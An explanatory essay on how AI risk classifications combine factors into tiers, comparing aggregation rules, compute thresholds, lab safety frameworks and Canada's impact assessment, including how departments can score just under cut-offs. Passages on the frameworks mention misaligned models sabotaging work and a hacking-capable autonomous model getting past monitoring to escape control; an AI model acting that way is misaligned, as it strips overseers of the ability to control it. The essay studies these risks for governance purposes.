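# How AI risk classifications combine several factors into one tier, and how the boundaries between tiers are gamed

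## How several risk factors become one tier

An AI risk classification is a set of rules that sorts AI systems into a few classes and attaches duties to each. Few people think a spam filter needs the same paperwork as a program that runs a chemical plant. Legislatures, government agencies, AI companies and businesses that use AI now publish such classifications. The duties range from none, through documentation and testing, to a ban.

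AI risk classifications have much the same parts everywhere. They start from several *factors*, the properties of a system that count towards its risk, such as how bad the harm could be, how far the system acts without a person's approval, and how many people it reaches. Someone grades the system on each factor, often from 1 to 5, and an *aggregation rule* combines the grades into a single result. *Cut-offs* divide the possible results into *tiers*, and a system's tier determines which duties apply. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is close to this pattern. It grades risk on application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application, and has five risk levels, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards.

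The aggregation rule looks like a technicality. It can change a system's tier even when nobody disputes a single grade.

### Why regulators use tiers

Sorting AI systems into tiers takes far fewer staff than examining each one separately and writing duties to fit, and it lets developers know their obligations without waiting for an examination to end. Tiers also serve proportionality, the principle that duties should grow with risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, observed in its 2021 *Regulatory Policy Outlook* that governments increasingly use risk when they design rules, and that this makes regulation more effective while holding down its burden. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* similarly describes the European Union's AI Act as a technique for keeping duties proportionate, but argues that important provisions of the Act do not really follow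 risk.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Most of its examples come from outside AI. US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue do not meet one of the coverage tests of the Fair Labor Standards Act, and so are not subject to its record-keeping duties. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as "systemically important" and get closer attention from the Federal Reserve.

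Bommasani and colleagues accept that most risks vary continuously while tier boundaries are discrete, so any line will put some near-identical cases on opposite sides. For example, a bank with just over $250 billion in assets is about as risky as a similar bank with just under that amount. They still defend thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, and they want policymakers to be able to revise the values and, if needed, replace the metric.

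### Four systems and four rules

An AI classification usually has to combine several grades into one tier, whereas a threshold on a bank's assets uses a single number. For example, four imaginary systems might each be graded from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) for severity of harm, autonomy and number of people affected.

- System A suggests drug doses for a rare disease. A wrong dose could kill, but a doctor decides every time and the patients are few: (5, 1, 1).
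- System B screens benefit claims across a region, and staff review some of its decisions: (3, 3, 3).
- System C runs a single industrial plant at night with little supervision: (4, 4, 1).
- System D ranks emergency patients in a handful of hospitals, where nurses can overrule it: (5, 2, 2).

This example compares four rules for entry to the top tier. Under a *maximum rule*, the highest grade alone sets the tier, and here a system qualifies if any grade reaches 4. An *additive score* is the sum of the grades, with a cut-off here of 9. A *joint condition* is met only if two or more factors all reach their cut-offs, and here severity and autonomy must both be at least 3. A *risk matrix* is a table that gives a tier for each pair of grades, usually likelihood and severity. The simple version here multiplies the grades for severity and people affected, and puts any product of 8 or more in the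 top tier.

| System | Severity, autonomy, people | Highest grade at least 4 | Sum at least 9 | Severity and autonomy both at least 3 | Severity × people at least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1, 1 | Yes (5) | No (7) | No | No (5) |
| B | 3, 3, 3 | No (3) | Yes (9) | Yes | Yes (9) |
| C | 4, 4, 1 | Yes (4) | Yes (9) | Yes | No (4) |
| D | 5, 2, 2 | Yes (5) | Yes (9) | No | Yes (10) |

Each of the four rules puts a different group of systems in the top tier. A qualifies under only one rule, while B, C and D each qualify under a different set of three.

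No cut-off on the plain sum can admit A and exclude B, as the maximum rule does, because B's sum is two points higher. Weighting the factors can reproduce the maximum rule's answers for these four systems. If severity counts three times, the totals are 17 for A, 15 for B, 17 for C and 19 for D, so a cut-off of 16 gives the same result. But the maximum rule would also admit a fifth system at (1, 5, 1), which is highly autonomous and otherwise mild, and the weighted sum would exclude it because its total is 9.

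Cut-offs also mean that changing a single grade can change the tier. If B's grade for people affected fell from 3 to 2, its sum would fall to 8 and it would leave the top tier, so its owner has a reason to dispute that grade.

Real classifications use all these rules and some others. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the maximum rule, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares their capability thresholds. Governments' impact assessments add up scores, while general risk management uses matrices. The EU AI Act uses a list of categories with exceptions, and classifications of AI agents use permission grades.

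One of the proposals for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools) contains a worked case of the same effect. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes an agent that can only read data. Its autonomy grade is 1 and its impact grade is 2, but it has access to 60 simple tools, the largest toolset in the inventory. The proposal's formula multiplies impact by autonomy, caps the tool score at 20, and combines the two with weights of 0.6 and 0.4:

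0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2

That score is well inside the lowest tier, which ends at 15.2. Simply adding the same product to the uncapped tool score gives 2 + 30 = 32, which is above the 28.5 where the highest tier begins. The comparison is a bit unfair to the plain sum, because the cut-offs belong to the other formula. Still, both calculations use the same facts about the agent, so the whole difference comes from arithmetic.

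### Grades rank, but they do not measure distance

Adding and multiplying grades raises a further problem, because a grade from 1 to 5 is normally *ordinal*, meaning that it puts cases in order without fixing how far apart they are. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the hardness of minerals as a classic example. On the Mohs scale, topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, so the two steps are equal. But in scratch tests that measure how much material comes off, corundum is nearly six times as hard as topaz, and diamond is 140 times as hard as corundum.

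If the numbers on a scale show only order, any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid. Suppose severity grade 4 means a lasting injury and grade 5 means a death, and an agency renumbers the top grade from 5 to 10. Every system keeps its place in the order of severity, but under the additive score A goes from 7 to 12 and D from 9 to 14, while B and C stay at 9. A had the lowest total of the four and now ranks above B and C. In the matrix, A's product rises from 5 to 10, which moves it into the top tier. The maximum rule and the joint condition give the same results as before because they depend only on whether a grade is at or above a threshold.

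This is a good argument for those two rules, but I would not call it decisive, and neither did Stevens.

 

Stevens held that, strictly, nobody should average ordinal grades, and that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between grades are unequal. But he granted the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. Munda and Nardo (2005) are less forgiving in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, a paper on the indices that rank countries. They say that arbitrarily converting ordinal scores into quantities is one way index builders break the conditions for a valid sum.

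Stevens's defence seems weaker for AI tiers than for psychology. A psychologist can check whether an average test score predicts anything, but an agency that adds a severity grade to an autonomy grade will often have no record of outcomes to check the total against. The maximum rule also depends on a judgement that somebody has to make, which is that a 4 for autonomy should have the same consequence as a 4 for severity.

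### Which risks may offset each other

The more fundamental difference between the rules is how far they allow *compensation*, where a low grade on one factor offsets a high grade on another. The additive score allows full compensation. System A has the maximum severity grade of 5, but its two grades of 1 keep its total below the cut-off.

Munda and Nardo show what this implies for weights. Write the score as

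I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a grade and each w is its weight. If the grade on factor j falls by one, the score falls by wⱼ. To restore it, the grade on factor r has to rise by wⱼ/wᵣ. That ratio is constant, whether the system is nearly harmless or at the top of every scale. Weights in a sum are therefore exchange rates. With severity counted three times, one grade of severity is worth three grades of autonomy, and anyone who picks the weight has agreed to that trade, knowingly or not. Most people who build indices choose weights to express importance, which Munda and Nardo call a theoretical inconsistency. The rate also depends on the scale. If an agency regraded people affected from 1 to 10 and left the weight alone, that factor would count for roughly twice as much as before.

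Full compensation can produce strange results. In a sustainability index, as Munda and Nardo point out, clean air can make up for a loss of drinking water. In the example above, the plain sum gives B, C and D the same score, 9, although an error by D could kill someone and an error by B would delay a payment.

Still, a low grade on one factor should sometimes offset a high grade on another. Total harm is harm per person multiplied by the number of people, so if both grades were true quantities, a small number of people would offset a high severity. There is also a serious case for putting B in the top tier, because three middling risks may together deserve more attention than one high grade, and a maximum rule cannot account for that. It is harder to say whether low autonomy should offset high severity. For A, that depends on whether the doctor catches the wrong doses, and a doctor who has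 seen five hundred correct suggestions in a row may miss them.

Multiplication also allows compensation, but less when grades are low. Under the matrix rule, a system with a 1 for people affected cannot reach 8 whatever its severity, because 5 × 1 is 5. This low grade excludes both A and C. Under the joint condition, a low grade for severity or autonomy also excludes a system, but the number of people affected is ignored.

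No formula can determine which of these rules is correct. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever statistical method produces them, and recommends a rule without compensation where several goals are equally legitimate and a gain on one cannot make up for a loss on another. Equal weights are a value judgement too, because they treat all factors as equally important. They can also count the same thing twice, as when an agency adds "daily uses" as a fourth factor alongside people affected and widely used systems score points for scale on both. Choosing an aggregation rule means deciding which risks may offset each other. An agency that adds up points lets a low score on one factor offset a high score on another, even if it never discussed whether it should.

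Some designers try to combine the highest grade with the average. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own AI agents, uses both across twelve risk dimensions so that a high grade is not "averaged away". An agent is low-risk if every dimension has a grade of 1 and the average is below 1.5. It is medium-risk if its highest grade is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. If the grades are whole numbers, the boundary between low and medium risk depends only on the highest grade, because the average cannot reach 1.5 unless at least one grade is 2 or more, which already rules out low risk.

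### Proxies

All of this requires grades, but often nobody can measure a risk directly. The classification then relies on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk. The best-known proxy in AI regulation is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Only the European threshold is in force, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026).

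*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for its risk, and training compute as a more indirect one. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, nevertheless judged compute the best available metric for a first selection. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can help to verify it. A compute threshold also exempts most small firms, because large training runs are expensive.

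The alternatives show why regulators accept such a distant proxy. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish thresholds based on the developer (its number of employees, say), the cost of building the model, the model's test results, and its impact, such as how many people use it. A developer knows its compute budget before training, but it gets test results only once the model exists and user numbers only after release. The measures closest to harm are therefore available too late for any duty that concerns how to train the model. Headcount is known from the start, but it is a poor guide because small companies can build very influential models, such as Bommasani and colleagues' example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

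The link between compute and capability has also weakened. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that changes made after the main training run could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning, one of the main methods, usually took only about 1% of the original compute. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. Ansari adds that a model can also gain ability by using more compute while it answers, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that would need 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴, below both thresholds, in a model that uses more compute to answer.

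Heim and Koessler, Ansari, and Bommasani and colleagues all conclude that compute should serve at most as an initial filter, followed by closer evaluation. If a harmless model crosses the compute threshold, the evaluation can show that it is harmless, and the regulator can relax the duties that apply to it. But a dangerous model below the threshold gets no such evaluation unless another rule requires one.

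## The maximum rule in AI labs' safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework states which dangerous abilities in a model would make an AI company add safeguards or stop work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, lists twelve developers with such a framework. The frameworks' main shared feature is a set of *capability thresholds*, which are levels of a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, at which the developer promises new protections.

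AI labs' safety frameworks loosely follow the maximum rule, because one alarming result is enough to trigger duties. But the largest labs now mostly use a closely related rule, and the difference affects how serious a mistake is.

Suppose a lab grades a model from 1 to 4 in each of four risk domains, such as cyberattacks. Under the maximum rule, the lab has the same duties for a model graded 3, 1, 1 and 1 as for one graded 3 in all four domains. Under *separate triggers*, the lab doesn't give the model an overall grade. Each domain has its own list of safeguards for each grade, and the lab must apply every safeguard listed for the model's grades. A 3 for cyberattacks requires protections against hacking but doesn't change how the model handles questions about pathogens.

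The maximum rule and separate triggers have the same result if every domain has the same list of safeguards and higher grades only add to it, because the list for the highest grade then contains all the others. A framework can therefore use the maximum rule for one kind of duty and separate triggers for another, as OpenAI's does.

### How OpenAI gave up its overall score

OpenAI began with a pure maximum rule. Its draft framework, published in December 2023, graded each model as low, medium, high or critical on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy, and the highest of the four grades became the model's overall score (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI could release a model only if the score, after safeguards, was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if the score was high or lower. A model that was still graded high for persuasion after safeguards could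 not be released, even if its other three grades were low.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no overall score. It also drops the "low" and "medium" grades, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work. Two thresholds, High and Critical, remain in each of three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

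The definitions describe what a model can do. In biology, a model is High if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in making a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In self-improvement, a model is High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One of the two tests for Critical is whether the model produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

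At High, the required protections depend on the category:

| Category at High | Security controls, such as protection against theft of the model | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before external release | No |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | For external release | For large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | No | No |

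A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. The last two columns are separate triggers, but the security column is the same in every row, so the maximum rule still applies to security controls, and a High grade in any category requires them. The rule also applies at the Critical level, because a Critical grade in any of the three categories means that OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

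*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one. It objects that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI mostly doesn't say how sure it must be that a safeguard works. The first objection seems right given OpenAI's own categories. A High grade for self-improvement brings only security controls, though a model that speeds up AI research from inside the company is an obvious candidate for misalignment safeguards.

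Part of that gap closes through a joint condition. OpenAI keeps a second list of five "Research Categories", abilities that it studies but does not yet track in the same way. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. If a model has this ability and is also High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI's listed response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment. In logical form, the condition is:

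long-range autonomy AND (biological and chemical OR cybersecurity OR self-improvement)

OpenAI's reason for worrying about the cybersecurity combination in particular is that a model that is skilled at hacking and can act alone for long periods might get past the barriers and monitoring around it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to control every other risk as well. However, the list is headed "potential response", which is weaker than the requirements in the table.

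People make the final decision. Automated tests have preset scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can order deeper studies. It judges the evidence as a whole before making a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. A committee of the board oversees the process.

The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the list and moved nuclear and radiological threats to the Research Categories. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its usage policies and other measures. Under a maximum rule, the list of domains matters a great deal because any listed domain can decide the outcome alone and unlisted domains have no effect on it. Removing persuasion therefore ended its influence on the framework's thresholds without changing how any other risk is graded.

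In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework again to suit more capable models. It still applied the existing thresholds when it designated its first Critical model, as its *Path to Astra* reported on September 1.

### Anthropic's thresholds and its written verdict

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also started with one level for a whole model. Its first policy, from 2023, defined "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In October 2024 Anthropic redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards, so that it could match protections to particular abilities. By March 2025 it had stopped defining each next level in advance, saying that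 thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". That is a fair objection to any overall tier, because models do not necessarily gain skill in biology and hacking at the same pace.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2. It has four thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known kind, with potentially catastrophic effects.
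- A model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.
- AI systems in high-stakes settings could, if misaligned, carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development and AI itself.

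Each threshold has its own response. For known weapons, Anthropic maintains its ASL-3 protections, which include automatic filters on dangerous exchanges and security against theft. For new weapons, it extends protections at least as strong to more uses. For sabotage, it describes its models' behaviour and its monitoring in regular Risk Reports. The research threshold has the longest list of measures, including ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development work and review by an outside expert.

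These are Anthropic's plans for itself. The policy also has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following regardless of what other developers do. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. Crossing a threshold therefore no longer means an automatic pause. Anthropic still commits to delay in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

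Two of the thresholds each combine several factors. The sabotage threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Because the threshold depends on use and access as well as ability, an unchanged model could cross it if the company gave it more access.

Anthropic considers the research threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In the second, AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation plausibly explains much of the change, so that the trend points to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a doubled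 year multiplies it by 81, because growth compounds. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November filing in which Anthropic stated that it had met the research threshold on the basis of expected future models.

Anthropic combines its risk domains only in a written Risk Report, which its experts produce every three to six months. The report assesses each threat and the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

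This overall assessment has no formula or cut-off, so executives can weigh several moderate risks together. It is also less predictable, because two careful executives could read the same report and reach opposite conclusions.

### Google DeepMind's levels and the EU's tiers

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels as its main thresholds. At these levels, a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections. The September 2025 version covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment. Version 3.1 merges the last two into one domain and adds a second kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains.

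When a model reaches a relevant critical level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model. Large-scale internal use also needs such a review at the advanced levels for machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company applies some protections before a model reaches any critical level. Its framework has separate triggers and no overall grade, although the company describes its assessments as holistic and ends them with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

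European rules supplement these voluntary documents. Providers of the most capable models can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. A provider that signs the safety chapter normally defines *systemic risk tiers* for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable, be based on model capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The provider then decides whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. The decision must include a *safety margin* to allow for weak tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail.

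The Code thus requires a judgement on overall risk but prescribes no aggregation rule. The provider chooses one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory and has no numbered tiers. For cyberattacks and weapons, tiers 2 and 3 repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical definitions almost word for word, but they are applied to a much smaller harm. The Preparedness Framework's definition of harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A threshold that suits the larger harm may well be too high for the smaller one, and the tier descriptions don't adjust for this.

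OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. Tier 2 describes a model that does sustained work at about the level of a human expert and can also reliably evade detection. A model with only one of these abilities fits neither tier 1 nor tier 2. To classify it, OpenAI would need to specify whether tier 2 requires both abilities (a joint condition) or either one (a maximum rule).

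### Why one bad grade should be enough

The argument for the maximum rule is that it stops low grades in some categories from offsetting a high grade in another. Such offsetting is hard to defend when the risk is a catastrophe, because a model's weakness at hacking does not make a pathogen created with its help any less deadly. If OpenAI had added up the grades in its 2023 draft, from 1 for low to 4 for critical, a model graded critical for weapons and low in the other three categories would have scored 7, while a model graded medium in all four would have scored 8.

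Separate triggers have the same advantage, and they do not require "high" to be equally serious in every domain. Nobody has a good way to compare the danger of expert help with a pathogen to the danger of a fast increase in research speed. With separate triggers, a lab only has to decide which safeguards suit each danger.

Using only the maximum score across categories also discards information. When a model already rated high in one category becomes high in a second, its overall score stays the same, so a rule based on that score adds no requirements. If each category has its own trigger, the second high rating requires its own safeguards.

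### Several moderate risks at once

Neither rule, though, can register risks that are serious only in combination. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab sets every threshold at a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. Model X has a 1.2% chance through cyberattacks and almost none through anything else. Model Y has a 0.8% chance in each of four domains. If the four risks are independent, the chance that Y causes at least one catastrophe is

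1 − 0.992⁴ ≈ 3.2%

Y is more than two and a half times as dangerous as X, and it passes every test.

A lab could reply that nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well enough to add them. This is true, and it is one reason the thresholds describe abilities. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) instead defines tiers by expected harm, the size of a harm weighted by its probability, and argues for a common standard that would let people aggregate risks and compare developers. Expected harms, unlike grades, can legitimately be added, but they are difficult to measure.

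Interactions between capabilities are a separate problem from adding up their risks. Hacking skill and long-range autonomy may each be tolerable alone but dangerous together, because each makes the other more useful. Joint conditions address this directly, and OpenAI's is a sensible example, but they cover only the combinations that somebody thought of. OpenAI's three tracked and five research categories make 28 possible pairs, and its framework covers a minority of them. A joint condition also has its own cut-offs, so a model just below the autonomy cut-off does not trigger the extra duty, however good it is at hacking.

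### False alarms

The maximum rule is sensitive to error because a mistake in any domain is enough to raise the overall grade. Suppose that a model is below the threshold in all four domains, and that each domain's assessment has a 10% chance of wrongly finding a crossing. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344, or about 34%

To bring the overall false-alarm rate back to 10%, the lab would need to cut the rate in each domain to about 2.6%. With the same tests, it could do so only by requiring stronger evidence of a crossing, which would cause it to miss more real crossings.

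Independence is a strong assumption because the same engineers often run all the tests on the same model, so a flaw in their method could distort several results together. If the four assessments always erred together, the chance of a false alarm would be 10%. The true chance is probably between 10% and the figure calculated by assuming independence.

Separate triggers produce as many false alarms as an overall grade, but each one brings in fewer unnecessary safeguards. Suppose each of the four domains has its own package of safeguards. At a 10% error rate, the lab wrongly applies an average of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 packages per model. If a high overall grade brought in all four packages, the average would be 4 × 0.344, or nearly 1.4. This is a good reason to prefer separate triggers wherever the safeguards differ between domains.

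A second assessment can also reduce false alarms. OpenAI follows its automated tests with "deep dives", such as expert studies or laboratory trials, when the advisory group wants more evidence. If the second assessment also had a 10% false-alarm rate, and the lab declared a crossing only when both assessments found one, the false-alarm rate per domain would fall to 1% and the combined rate to about 4%. But if each assessment also missed 10% of real crossings, this rule would raise the miss rate to 19%, which is a poor trade when the risks are catastrophic.

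Labs have leaned towards *precautionary classification*, which means treating a model as over a threshold unless the evidence rules that out. OpenAI counts this as part of its safety margin, and in August applied it to a model for which it could not rule out Critical ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). From October 2024, Anthropic required a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from its thresholds. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found it increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed one of its research thresholds. It maintained that the model had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage.

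Precautionary classification makes false alarms more common, and its defence is that misses are worse. Let p be the probability that a model has really crossed a threshold, C the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and L the loss from leaving out necessary ones. Applying the safeguards is the better choice if

pL > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (C + L)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the lab should act on any probability above 1%, and a 34% false-alarm rate is tolerable.

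The argument weakens as C grows. C is small for safeguards such as an extra filter on questions about pathogens, and largest at OpenAI's Critical level, where crossing the threshold in any one of three categories halts development until the company has adequate safeguards. With the same 10% error rate and independent errors, the chance of an unnecessary halt would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

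## Additive scores in impact assessments

Adding up points is the simplest way to make several moderate risks count. Every grade adds to the total, whereas a model with a middling grade in every domain triggers nothing under the AI labs' rules. Canada's government uses this method in its *impact assessment*, a questionnaire that a department completes before it uses software to make or support decisions about people.

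Munda and Nardo showed that the weights in a sum are exchange rates between harms. These weights are easy to overlook in a questionnaire because nobody has to write them down. Each answer adds points to the score, and two answers that add the same number of points count as equally bad.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) has been compulsory for most federal departments since 2019. It covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a person or helps an official to make one, including systems that contain no AI. In the current version, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes, 65 risk questions in six areas carry up to 169 points:

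| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The impact area covers effects on people's rights, health and finances, and how long those effects last. The data area covers matters such as personal information and security classification, and is worth slightly more points.

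The total, as a percentage of 169, gives one of four impact levels. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76% to 100%. These ranges leave small gaps. For example, 43 points is 25.4%, which falls between Levels I and II. If each level begins just above 25%, 50% or 75%, Level II starts at 43 points, Level III at 85 and Level IV at 127.

The level determines the department's duties. The main ones, from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, are these:

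| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person must decide | A person must decide |
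| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Guidance from the Government of Canada (2025) likewise requires at least one expert at Levels II and III. The 50% cut-off matters most because a department can completely automate decisions that score below it. Above it, a person must take part at specific points and make the final decision, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also notes. This requirement may remove much of the saving that led the department to automate.

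### How precautions lower the score

A department also answers 41 questions about *mitigation*, the precautions it has taken. The questions are worth up to 77 points, 10 for consultations and 67 for measures such as audit trails, privacy protection and ways for people to challenge a decision. A mitigation score below 80% of the maximum has no effect on the level. At 80% or more, the department deducts 15% from its raw risk score.

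Take a system with 93 risk points, or 55%, which is Level III. The natural reading of the rule is a deduction of 15% *of the score*:

93 × 0.85 = 79.05 points, or 46.8%

The system drops to Level II. On another reading, the department would deduct 15 percentage points, and the resulting 40% would also be Level II. The two readings give different levels for somewhat higher scores. A raw score of 60% falls to 51% on the first reading and stays in Level III, but it falls to 45% on the second, which is Level II. On the first reading, the deduction can move any system with 85 to 99 risk points out of Level III, and no system can drop by more than one level.

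The deduction also has a cut-off. A department needs 62 mitigation points, since 80% of 77 is 61.6. With 61, the system above keeps all 93 risk points and a person must make its decisions. One more mitigation point removes almost 14 risk points, and the software may then decide alone.

Reaching 62 points takes deliberate effort, and many of the measures are worth having, but they need not address the risk that put the system in Level III. An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 46 mitigation points, so a department needed 37 for the deduction. In published assessments from that period, a department earned a total of 3 points for letting staff override the system and logging those overrides. A department could therefore have skipped both, reached 80% through records and consultations, and avoided the requirement that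 a person make the decision.

The safeguards that the directive prescribes for each level do not change the level. A Level III system stays at Level III after the department adds the compulsory human decision, and only a new assessment with updated information can change its level. Otherwise, adding a safeguard would lower the level and so remove the duty to keep that safeguard. The deduction partly recreates this problem, because measures that count as mitigation can lower the level and so remove the duty to keep other safeguards.

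### What the published assessments contain

Departments must publish their final results. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that they had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department, IRCC. *CIMM* (2023), IRCC's official reply to an inquiry, counted seven from the department, including those for Level II systems that sort visitor visa and spousal applications.

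Three assessments give a closer look at the scores:

| System | Version of the questionnaire | Risk points | Mitigation points | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work permit applications (IRCC) | 0.10.0 | 52 | 35 | II |
| Old benefit claims, one-time backlog | 0.9.1 | 27 | 27 | II |
| Benefit claims, later project | 0.10.0 | 30 | 29 | I |

Version 0.10.0 had a maximum of 126 risk points, so the work permit system scored 41% and the later benefits project 24%. Level II began at 32 points, two more than the benefits project scored. The work permit system was two points short of qualifying for the mitigation deduction, but the deduction would only have reduced its score to about 44, which was still Level II.

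Five assessments, counting those of the visa and spouse systems, are far too few to show how scores cluster. Four are at Level II and one is at Level I, with exact scores for only three. Even all 22 assessments would be a weak basis for testing whether scores bunch just under a cut-off. If one score in ten landed there without any gaming, we would expect about two of the 22 there, and chance alone would put five or more there about 6% of the time.

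The two benefits assessments are still informative, because they come from the same department, the same analyst and nearly the same software. Both systems use machine learning to predict whether recalculating an old employment insurance claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the claims where nothing would change. The earlier of Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model meant to clear a backlog once. The later project has a broader aim, in a programme that generates about 300,000 recalculations a year.

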